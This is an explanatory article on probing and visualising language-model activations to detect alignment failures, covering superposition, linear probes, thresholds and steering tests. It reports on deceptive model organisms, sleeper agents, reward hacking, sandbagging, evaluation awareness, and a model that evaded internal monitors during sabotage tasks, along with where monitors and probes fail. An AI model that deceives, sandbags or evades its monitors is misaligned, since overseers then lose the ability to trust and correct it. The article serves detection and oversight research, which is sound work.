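# Probing and visualising neural networks to detect alignment failures

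## What happens inside a network and what an alignment failure is

Probing and visualisation are two ways of examining what a neural network computes between input and output. A probe is a small classifier trained on the network's internal numbers to predict some property, such as whether the network is producing a statement that it represents as false. Visualisation turns the same numbers into something a person can inspect, such as an image, a list of examples, a diagram or a passage of text. Both belong to interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their behaviour, and researchers use both to look for alignment failures. A system has an alignment failure when it pursues, or is disposed to pursue, something other than what its developers and users intended.

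Probing and visualisation are necessary because developers do not write the rules a language model uses to answer a question. Instead, training adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the outputs score well. Anyone who has the parameters can run the model and record every step of its computation, but the recording consists of unlabelled numbers.

### From a prompt to an output

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in a stack of layers. To process the prompt "The capital of France is", the software first splits it into about five tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then converts each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and sends these vectors through the layers.

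Each layer has two steps. The first, attention, moves information between positions, so that the vector at "is" can take in information from "France" and "capital". The second applies a small network of artificial neurons, each of which outputs one number, to every position separately. Each step computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the vector after a layer equals the vector before it plus two updates. Researchers call this running vector, which every layer reads from and adds to, the residual stream. The list of numbers at one layer and one position is called an activation. In a network with 60 layers and 5,000 numbers per vector, a five-token prompt produces 300 such activations, or 1.5 million numbers.

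After the last layer, the software turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, with "Paris" presumably near the top. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Reasoning models use this loop to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A model can therefore work something out in text, which people can read, or within its layers, where only the activations record it.

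This picture of one pass per token may already be too simple for some systems. Fortune (2026) covered reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped transformers, which send the vectors through the same layers more than once before producing a token. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until no human could follow a model's reasoning.

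### Concepts as directions

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so they can't be read in the simplest way, by matching each neuron to one concept. According to a lay history of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, researchers looked for such a match, for example a neuron that always fires for cats, and did not find one.

A more useful unit is the direction, a vector in the space of possible activations along which some property of the input or the model's state varies. In the blog's example, a researcher runs texts about cats through a network with three neurons, averages the activations and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35). If that vector is the cat direction, an activation that points the same way suggests the network is processing something about cats, even though no single neuron means "cat".

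Representing concepts as directions also helps a language model represent the concepts it might need, which far outnumber its neurons. A space with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more than n concepts, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

A team at Anthropic studied superposition in very small networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the formulas for these networks. The network takes a list of feature values, f, where a feature is roughly a concept, and compresses it into a shorter vector, x = Wf. The columns of the matrix W are the features' directions. The network then computes an estimate of the original list, f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and b is an adjustment that the network learns.

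*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the problem with three colours and only two dimensions. Suppose the directions are three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart: red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). Multiplying a point by each arrow gives a reading for each colour. With b at zero, the results are:

| Colours present | Point in the plane | Raw readings (red, green, blue) | After ReLU |
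|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single colour is recovered perfectly, two colours are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. The scheme works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. This is plausible for language, since any one sentence involves a tiny share of all possible concepts.

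Packing in more features reduces accuracy even when only one is active at a time. With five arrows, 72 degrees apart, a feature at full strength produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. Setting b to −0.31 removes the false readings but cuts the true one to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, describes the same trade-off, in which the nonlinear step suppresses small interference but also shrinks the real values. The review also reports that without this step, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number active at once.

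So a detector that reads one direction will also pick up some signal from other concepts whose directions overlap with it. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, and deception may be one of them. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) cites work suggesting that models may represent different forms of deception differently, or along many directions at once.

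### The kinds of failure

Lying is harder to define for a language model than for a person, because the usual definition involves an intention to deceive. Hollinsworth and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, avoid the question of intent and look for knowing falsehoods, meaning responses that assert at least one statement the model believes to be false. A true answer falls outside this definition, even if it is misleading, unless the model mistakenly believes part of it to be false.

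Researchers then need a test for belief, and they accept any of three kinds of evidence. First, the conversation may already contain the fact, as when a tool reports a failed check and the model tells the user that the check passed; this is the only kind of evidence visible in the transcript. Second, the model may give one answer in a neutral setting and the opposite answer when the prompt adds pressure or an incentive. Third, researchers may know that the model could not have fitted its training data without learning the fact.

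That matters when a model has a hidden goal. One of the models in the study fabricates citations when users ask about AI safety, and it was also trained to deny this. If that model and one without the goal are both asked whether they do this, they can both answer no in the same words. Even a careful reader couldn't tell the lie from the honest answer using the transcripts, so any difference has to be in the models. When Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a comparison of this type, with the written reasoning removed, their probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones.

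A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues without disclosing it. A model can also learn the wrong goal from training without concealing anything. For example, if the exit in every training maze is at the right-hand wall, an agent may learn to go right instead of learning to find the exit. Both goals produce the same behaviour until the exit is somewhere else, so good training results don't show which one the agent learned.

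Sabotage means acting against the user's interests while appearing to do the assigned work. Experimenters often set it up as a side task by giving an agent with software tools an ordinary assignment and a secret instruction to do something the user never asked for. This provides clear labels, but a model that sabotages on instruction may differ internally from one that does so unprompted.

In reward hacking, a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers planted hints pointing to wrong answers and rewarded models for choosing those answers. The models often wrote false justifications for their choices and did not mention using the hints.

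Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is not an alignment failure in itself, but it makes tests for such failures less reliable. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it behaves with ordinary users. This is a practical problem because, according to Exame, OpenAI found in November 2026 that six models wrote down a suspicion of being tested far more often in one evaluation than in real coding work.

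In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judges most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, mentions later incidents of cyber exploits against real people and systems, and of attempts to cover up disallowed actions.

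Even so, spontaneous deception is too rare to supply many test cases, and outsiders can seldom be sure what a model believed at the time. Researchers therefore train models, such as the citation fabricator above, to have a known flaw so that they can check whether a detection method finds it. They call these models "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology.

A weakness of model organisms is that training may not install exactly what their makers intended. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to behave normally with free users. Their probe flagged the model's denials of this goal to business customers, but almost never its denials to free users. They suggest that the model may, in a sense, not believe it has the goal when it is talking to a free user. If so, the probe was right not to flag those denials, which had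 been wrongly labelled as lies. But the same reasoning could be used to excuse a probe that missed a real lie, so it needs separate evidence each time.

### Named properties and open-ended displays

To build a probe, researchers must decide in advance what to look for, collect examples with and without it, and train a classifier to tell them apart. The probe produces a number that researchers can compare with the truth and software can compute for millions of conversations. But a probe for lying gives no warning of a failure that involves no false statement.

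Most visualisation is open-ended. The researcher picks a part of the network, displays whatever makes it respond, and only then tries to name the pattern. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of learned features, are also open-ended. These methods can reveal patterns nobody thought to label, but researchers then have to guess what the patterns mean. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection. Researchers often combine visualisation with probing, because a pattern noticed in a display can become the target of a probe.

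With either approach, finding information in an activation does not show that the model uses it. A probe on a middle layer might accurately predict whether a prompt comes from a safety test, but later layers may not use that information. To find out, researchers add a vector to the activations, which they call steering, or suppress a direction, and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic built a probe for the concept of being in a test, then suppressed that concept in its model Claude Mythos Preview to see what would happen.

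Superposition also complicates interventions. In the colour example, deleting everything along the red arrow also lowers the reading for pure green from 1 to 0.75. A change in behaviour after an intervention may therefore come partly from concepts the researcher did not mean to change.

### Why written reasoning has become a weaker guide

Reading the chain of thought has been an easier option for reasoning models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, but warns that the advantage may be fragile.

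There were early signs that models' written reasoning leaves things out. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) added hints to test questions and checked whether models mentioned the hints that changed their answers. According to Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These figures may overstate the problem. Exame also cites later work by Zaman and Srivastava showing that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test counted as faithful on other measures.

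In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to put incriminating information there. It could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and the company found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text. OpenAI still concluded that auditing has to go beyond the chain of thought.

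Part of the explanation is that models need written reasoning less. Gould and Ward (2026), in *Think Fast*, tested frontier models on more than 30,000 questions without written reasoning. They measured difficulty by the time a human would need, and found that the length of task models complete with 50% success has doubled roughly every year for six years, to just over three minutes for GPT-5.5. Their median projection passes 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, with wide uncertainty. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to reason without text to better pretraining and some architecture changes. It also finds that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to get harder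 as models become more capable.

Reading a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse at detecting violations. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, which Exame also reports, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or a reason for the difference. This is one result from one pair of closely related models, and other experiments have found that seeing the reasoning helps.

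Anthropic was reporting the same trend by December 2026. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning, and that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

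## How a probe is built and what its score means

The simplest monitor that reads activations is a linear probe, a method that began with image classifiers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, left a network's own parameters alone and trained a separate classifier on each layer's activations to predict what a picture showed. They compared these probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. The probe at layer k computes

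f(hₖ) = softmax(W hₖ + b)

where hₖ is the activation, W and b are the probe's own parameters, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

In the image classifier ResNet-50, the probes' error fell at almost every step, from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. No layer can add information about the picture that the pixels didn't contain, but later layers can make that information easier for a linear classifier to extract. Alain and Bengio compare a photo of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains all the information in the photo, but a person would struggle to recognise the lion from it. So a probe's score measures how accessible some information is, and a low score doesn't prove that the information is absent.

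They also used probes to find a fault in a 128-layer network they had built with a shortcut past the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the skipped layers, which the training results alone would not have revealed.

### Choosing examples and activations

Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the same labels as the network itself, but they pointed out that a probe can use any labels. To find out whether a language model represents a statement as true, researchers need true and false statements that differ in as little else as possible. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simple templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", filled with facts that the model almost certainly knew.

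Even in these examples, true statements about cities tend to be more probable pieces of text, so a probe could succeed by detecting probability instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark added negated versions to separate the two. In "The city of Paris is not in France", the most probable ending makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and probability was −0.63 across the negated set, compared with 0.85 for the originals. Probes trained on both sets transferred better to other topics, mostly because they were more accurate on other negated statements.

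Current datasets apply the same idea on a larger scale. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts. They made many of them by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation and answering it with either "Yes" or "No", so the same conversation could end honestly or dishonestly. They used equal numbers of honest and dishonest answers and controlled for length so that the probe couldn't tell them apart by length.

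Next, the researchers run the model on every example and record its activations at a chosen layer and token. To make this choice, Marks and Tegmark ran the model on "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and on the same statement with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". They then copied activations one at a time from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's answer about whether the statement was true. One group that affected the answer was over the statement's last word and the punctuation after it. They recorded activations over the punctuation, because those over the last word sometimes mainly reflected which word it was.

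### Fitting the classifier

For a yes-or-no property, the usual classifier is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activation x by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training picks w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A true statement with p = 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, while one with p = 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

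A simpler option needs no optimisation. Average the activations of the true statements to get μ⁺, average those of the false statements to get μ⁻, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The score of a new activation is then θ·x. Marks and Tegmark call this mass-mean probing.

The two methods can find different directions. Take a model with two-dimensional activations in which truth moves a point along the horizontal axis, and formal wording moves it diagonally. Four statements might give these results:

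| Statement | Activation | Difference of means, θ = (2, 0) | Logistic regression, w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, formal | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| True, informal | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| False, formal | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| False, informal | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The mean of the true points is (1, 0) and the mean of the false points is (−1, 0), so θ is (2, 0). With a threshold of zero, this direction misclassifies two of the four statements because wording affects the score. Logistic regression tilts the direction until the effect of wording cancels out, and classifies all four correctly.

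But (2, 0) is the step from each false statement to the true one with the same wording. Adding (1, −1) to the false, informal statement gives (−2, −3), which the logistic probe scores as true. That point corresponds to a true statement with less formal wording than any of the examples. Adding the direction that classifies best therefore changes formality as well as truth, which matters for the steering tests below.

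The difference of means depends on balanced data. If every true example were formal and every false one informal, θ would be (6, 4), which mixes truth with wording. For test data that resembles the training data, Marks and Tegmark correct θ by multiplying it by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the points spread around their class means. Under some idealised assumptions, the corrected direction matches the one logistic regression finds.

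### Thresholds, AUROC and rare events

Someone has to set a threshold to turn a probe's score into a monitoring decision. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose the threshold on a validation set that shared no prompts with the training set, and gave the most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic. They then tested on data that differed from both sets, to avoid tuning the threshold on the kind of data used for the final test.

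AUROC measures a detector's performance without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the table above, there are four ways to pair a true statement with a false one. The difference of means ranks three of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75, and logistic regression ranks all four correctly.

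A probe's score often drops considerably on new data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) trained a logistic regression on role-playing scenarios, using one layer's activations from a small Llama model, averaged over each response. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.87 on three other deception datasets, while probes trained on those datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect deception in those datasets, but the first probe had learned a direction that was partly specific to role-play.

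A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless as a monitor. For example, a detector that scores 1% of honest responses above every lie and the other 99% below every lie has an AUROC of 0.99, but it catches no lies at any threshold that flags fewer than 1% of honest responses. Researchers therefore also report recall (the share of real cases flagged) at a fixed false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases flagged).

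Even a good result on these measures can mean mostly false alarms when the failure is rare. Suppose a model gives 1,000,000 responses, 100 of which are lies, and a probe has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate:

| | Responses | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 100 | 95 |
| Honest responses | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real. For half the alarms to be real at the same recall, the probe could flag only about 1 in 10,500 honest responses. Even measuring such a low rate is hard, because a test set of 10,000 honest responses would produce only about one false alarm on average.

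The probe is still useful here, because it cuts the number of responses to check by 99% and misses only five lies. A slower, more accurate monitor could then check the responses the probe flagged. If that monitor also flagged 1% of honest responses, and its errors were independent of the probe's, about 100 false alarms would remain. In practice there would probably be more, because any detector tends to flag some of the same honest responses.

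Kramár and colleagues built a version of this two-stage system. It uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high and sends the rest to a language model. Sending 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. Using only the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check every prompt, because the monitored model has already computed the activations.

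### Combining tokens and layers

A probe has to turn the activations from a whole response into one score. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares four simple ways of combining tokens: the mean, the maximum, the last token alone, and a weighted average.

The choice between the mean and the maximum of the token scores can matter a lot when text length varies. Suppose ten tokens of a request are harmful and score 5 each, while harmless tokens score −1. In a 20-token prompt, the mean is 2 and the probe flags it. In a 1,000-token prompt, the same ten tokens leave a mean of −0.94, and the probe misses it. The maximum is 5 in both cases, but a single harmless token that happens to score high can also cause a false alarm, and long texts contain more such tokens.

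A compromise is to average the scores over short windows and take the highest average. With windows of ten tokens, the harmful passage still scores 5, while one stray token surrounded by harmless ones scores −0.4. Kramár and colleagues also tested a running average, where each new value is half the current token's score plus half the previous average. The final score is the highest value reached.

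An attention probe learns which tokens to emphasise. It has two vectors, q and v, and computes

score = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·xⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·xₖ)

Here xⱼ is the activation at token j. The vector v scores each token for the property, and q determines the token's weight in the average, so the probe can ignore filler words, for example. But Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long inputs, so they replaced the weighted average with a maximum or with windows. They wanted probes trained on short prompts to work on long ones, because training on long prompts cost over ten times as much for similar results.

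No combination rule helps if the information isn't accessible at the tokens the probe reads. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model will emit a particular marker. The best had a median AUROC of 0.66 across four benchmarks when it read the position just before the model began reasoning. At positions further into the reasoning, AUROC fell to near chance on two of the benchmarks.

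Probe designers face similar choices about which layers to read and how to combine them. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) joins the activations from several layers into one long vector and applies a linear probe to it. Hollinsworth and colleagues read six layers, spaced from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. For their simpler probes, they train one per layer and average those that learned something, which they define as a training loss below 0.6 (guessing gives 0.69). Their largest, the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines information first across tokens and then across layers.

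Larger probes can also detect patterns that no single direction captures. For instance, if a property is present when exactly one of two features is active, a linear probe can't separate the cases, but a small network with a hidden layer can. However, a probe that can learn complicated patterns may learn to do the task itself rather than reveal what the model has computed.

### How much of the score comes from the probe

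Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this problem using ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo's activations. For comparison, they made a control task in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "run" might always be tagged as an adverb. ELMo can't have represented these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag.

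A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one, so the larger probe's high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags.

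Selectivity could also change which layer looked best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which makes it easier for a probe to memorise labels for individual words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design of the control task. It notes that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but always has the same tag in the control, and that the ideal solution to the control is pure memorisation. The two tasks therefore differ in more than whether the model represents the answer, so the gap between their scores has no simple interpretation.

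Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives each correct label probability p, the cost is

L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

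A label that the probe predicts with probability 0.5 takes one bit to send, and one that it predicts with probability 0.99 takes about 0.015 bits. But Bob needs the probe too, so a complicated probe makes the message longer.

One way to account for that is to send the labels in blocks. Alice sends a small first block without using a probe, she and Bob train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. If the labels are clearly related to the activations, the probe becomes accurate early and the message is short.

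On ELMo's first layer, the probe's accuracy was 97.5% for real parts of speech and 91.9% for random tags. The message lengths were much further apart, at 96 and 515 kilobits. On the input layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags still took far more bits to send (302 against 173 kilobits).

Both tests compare real labels with arbitrary ones, so a probe can pass them by detecting a real property that correlates with the target. Researchers now often design controls around a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a written chain of thought will work when transplanted into another run. Earlier activations work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the controls shuffles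 labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between position and label but removes any other pattern in the labels. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another, so they were detecting more than position.

### Whether the model uses the information

Even a selective probe may read information that the model doesn't use. To test for this, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed information from BERT, another early language model. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the direction it had found from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. Because deleting any directions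 might do damage, they also deleted the same number of random ones for comparison. The results, in percent, were:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
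| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Probes could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% from always guessing the most common answer, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much the model relied on the property. The unused information may have mattered at an earlier layer. Its importance also depended slightly on the task. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing the phrase-start information lowered its score by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions.

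Removing a property from a network's representations is an imprecise test, because it deletes only what a linear probe can find and may also delete correlated information. Removing detailed part-of-speech information required deleting 585 directions, and deleting that many at random was enough to cut word-prediction accuracy by more than a third.

Steering is a more specific causal test, because researchers predict which way behaviour should change. Marks and Tegmark gave Llama 2 models statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" and asked whether they were true. They then added a truth direction to the models' activations on false statements and subtracted it from those on true ones. An effect of 0 means the model's answers didn't change, and 1 means it labelled false statements true as confidently as it labelled true ones without steering, or the reverse for true statements.

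With directions learned from statements about cities and their negations, the 13-billion-parameter model gave these results:

| Direction found by | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |

The two probes had very similar accuracy on the Spanish statements, so accuracy did not reveal this difference. The difference was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where logistic regression was slightly ahead in one of the two tests. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) also suggests that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for running such experiments, supports the main steering result, reporting effects of 0.88 and 0.98 for the difference of means.

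However, successful steering doesn't prove that researchers have named a direction correctly. Marks and Tegmark also trained a direction to separate probable from improbable text that made no factual claims. On some datasets it classified truth worse than chance, yet it steered the 13-billion-parameter model with effects of 0.70 and 0.54. In the Spanish statements, truth and probability are strongly correlated, so the experiment can't fully separate them.

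A direction that fails to steer a model can still be a good detector. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares truth directions specific to one domain with a general direction that works across domains. Steering with most of the specific directions moved the model's answers as predicted, while steering with the general one consistently moved them the opposite way. The paper concludes that general directions may be enough for monitoring, but that reliably changing behaviour seems to need specific ones. Steering is therefore useful evidence about what a probe measures, but the most important test of a monitoring probe is whether it works on new cases.

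### Searching for truth without labels

All the methods so far need labels, which is a problem if people can't tell whether a model's answers are true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which tries to find what a model knows without labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

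They take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They record an activation for each version, then subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions. This removes the obvious difference in the final word. A linear probe then converts the two activations into probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that each version is true. Training minimises the average of

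[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. Without the second term, a probe could output 0.5 for everything and have no loss. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two outputs of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The formula doesn't determine which side means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result.

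Across ten datasets and five models, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. The most interesting result for detecting dishonesty is that starting prompts with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but didn't lower the probe's accuracy.

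Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the formula doesn't single out knowledge. A probe could track any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, by setting p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, which is the lowest a probe for truth could reach.

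This proof shows only that such a probe would score perfectly, not that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They randomly added "Banana" to half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. The probes' accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes perfectly separated the reviews by the added word. In a more realistic version, a character called Alice gave a random opinion of each review, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

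Real data doesn't contain planted words, but a probe can be misled without them. In another experiment, the prompt only described Alice's general attitude, and almost half of the probes still learned her opinion on the relevant questions. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty in distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. This objection seems to rule out treating consistency as a signature of belief, though truth may still be the most prominent feature in some datasets. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later attempt to improve the method, acknowledges that although subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

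### What current practice has kept

The measurements from experiments on ELMo, BERT and the models of 2022 are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use several of the methods. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a baseline for judging probe accuracy. Logistic regression on the residual stream is still the standard that larger probes must outperform.

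Contrast pairs are also still used, but with labels. After a model responds, Hollinsworth and colleagues add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and run the probe once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The final score is the difference between the two results. If the subject of a conversation raises both by the same amount, the difference doesn't change, which removes one source of false alarms. They also compare the probe with the model's tendency to admit or deny the lie, measured from the probabilities it gives to the two answers, because a probe that did no better would add nothing to simply asking the model.

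To get reliable labels, they train the probes mostly on falsehoods that the conversation itself contradicts, then test whether the probes also detect lies about things only the model knows. This still requires some cases where researchers can establish what the model believes. When nobody can, as in the situation Burns and colleagues had in mind, researchers have no direct way to check whether a probe is right.

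## Probes for lying, sabotage and reward hacking

Most research on deception probes uses models that researchers have told or trained to lie. Early probes detected these lies very well, but they often did much worse when later experiments changed the kind of lie, the writing style or the way the model had come to lie.

### The first deception probes

In 2024 a team at Anthropic published early probes for catching sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave badly only when a trigger phrase appears. The probes learned from conversations that included a follow-up question to the model, as did a newer method in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026). But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a sleeper agent may only be executing a conditioned reflex, as the Anthropic team had also suggested. If so, a probe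 that catches sleeper agents might still miss a model that deceives people to achieve a goal.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tried to detect the intention to deceive. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues presented simple statements to the model as its own responses, such as one saying that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth. Each statement followed a system prompt, which is where developers put their instructions. One version of the prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other told it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They then trained a logistic regression to predict from the activations which version the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe had to make its prediction before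 the text showed whether the statement was true.

They then tested the probe on more realistic deception. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives an insider tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it makes the trade anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and the model can confess or lie. Another test involved sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on safety evaluations. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets like these, and they reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate.

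That recall was probably too high. When Cooney and colleagues replicated the work, they could match the recall figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe's score for a response is an average over its tokens, so the threshold should be the level that 1% of harmless responses exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the harmless responses and used the level that 1% of tokens exceeded. With the threshold corrected, recall fell to 73.2%. The mistake doesn't affect the AUROC.

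The probe also raised false alarms on fiction and role-play. Natarajan and colleagues cite follow-up work suggesting that the probe may have been partly detecting the difference between stating facts and writing creatively.

### Changing the lie and the style

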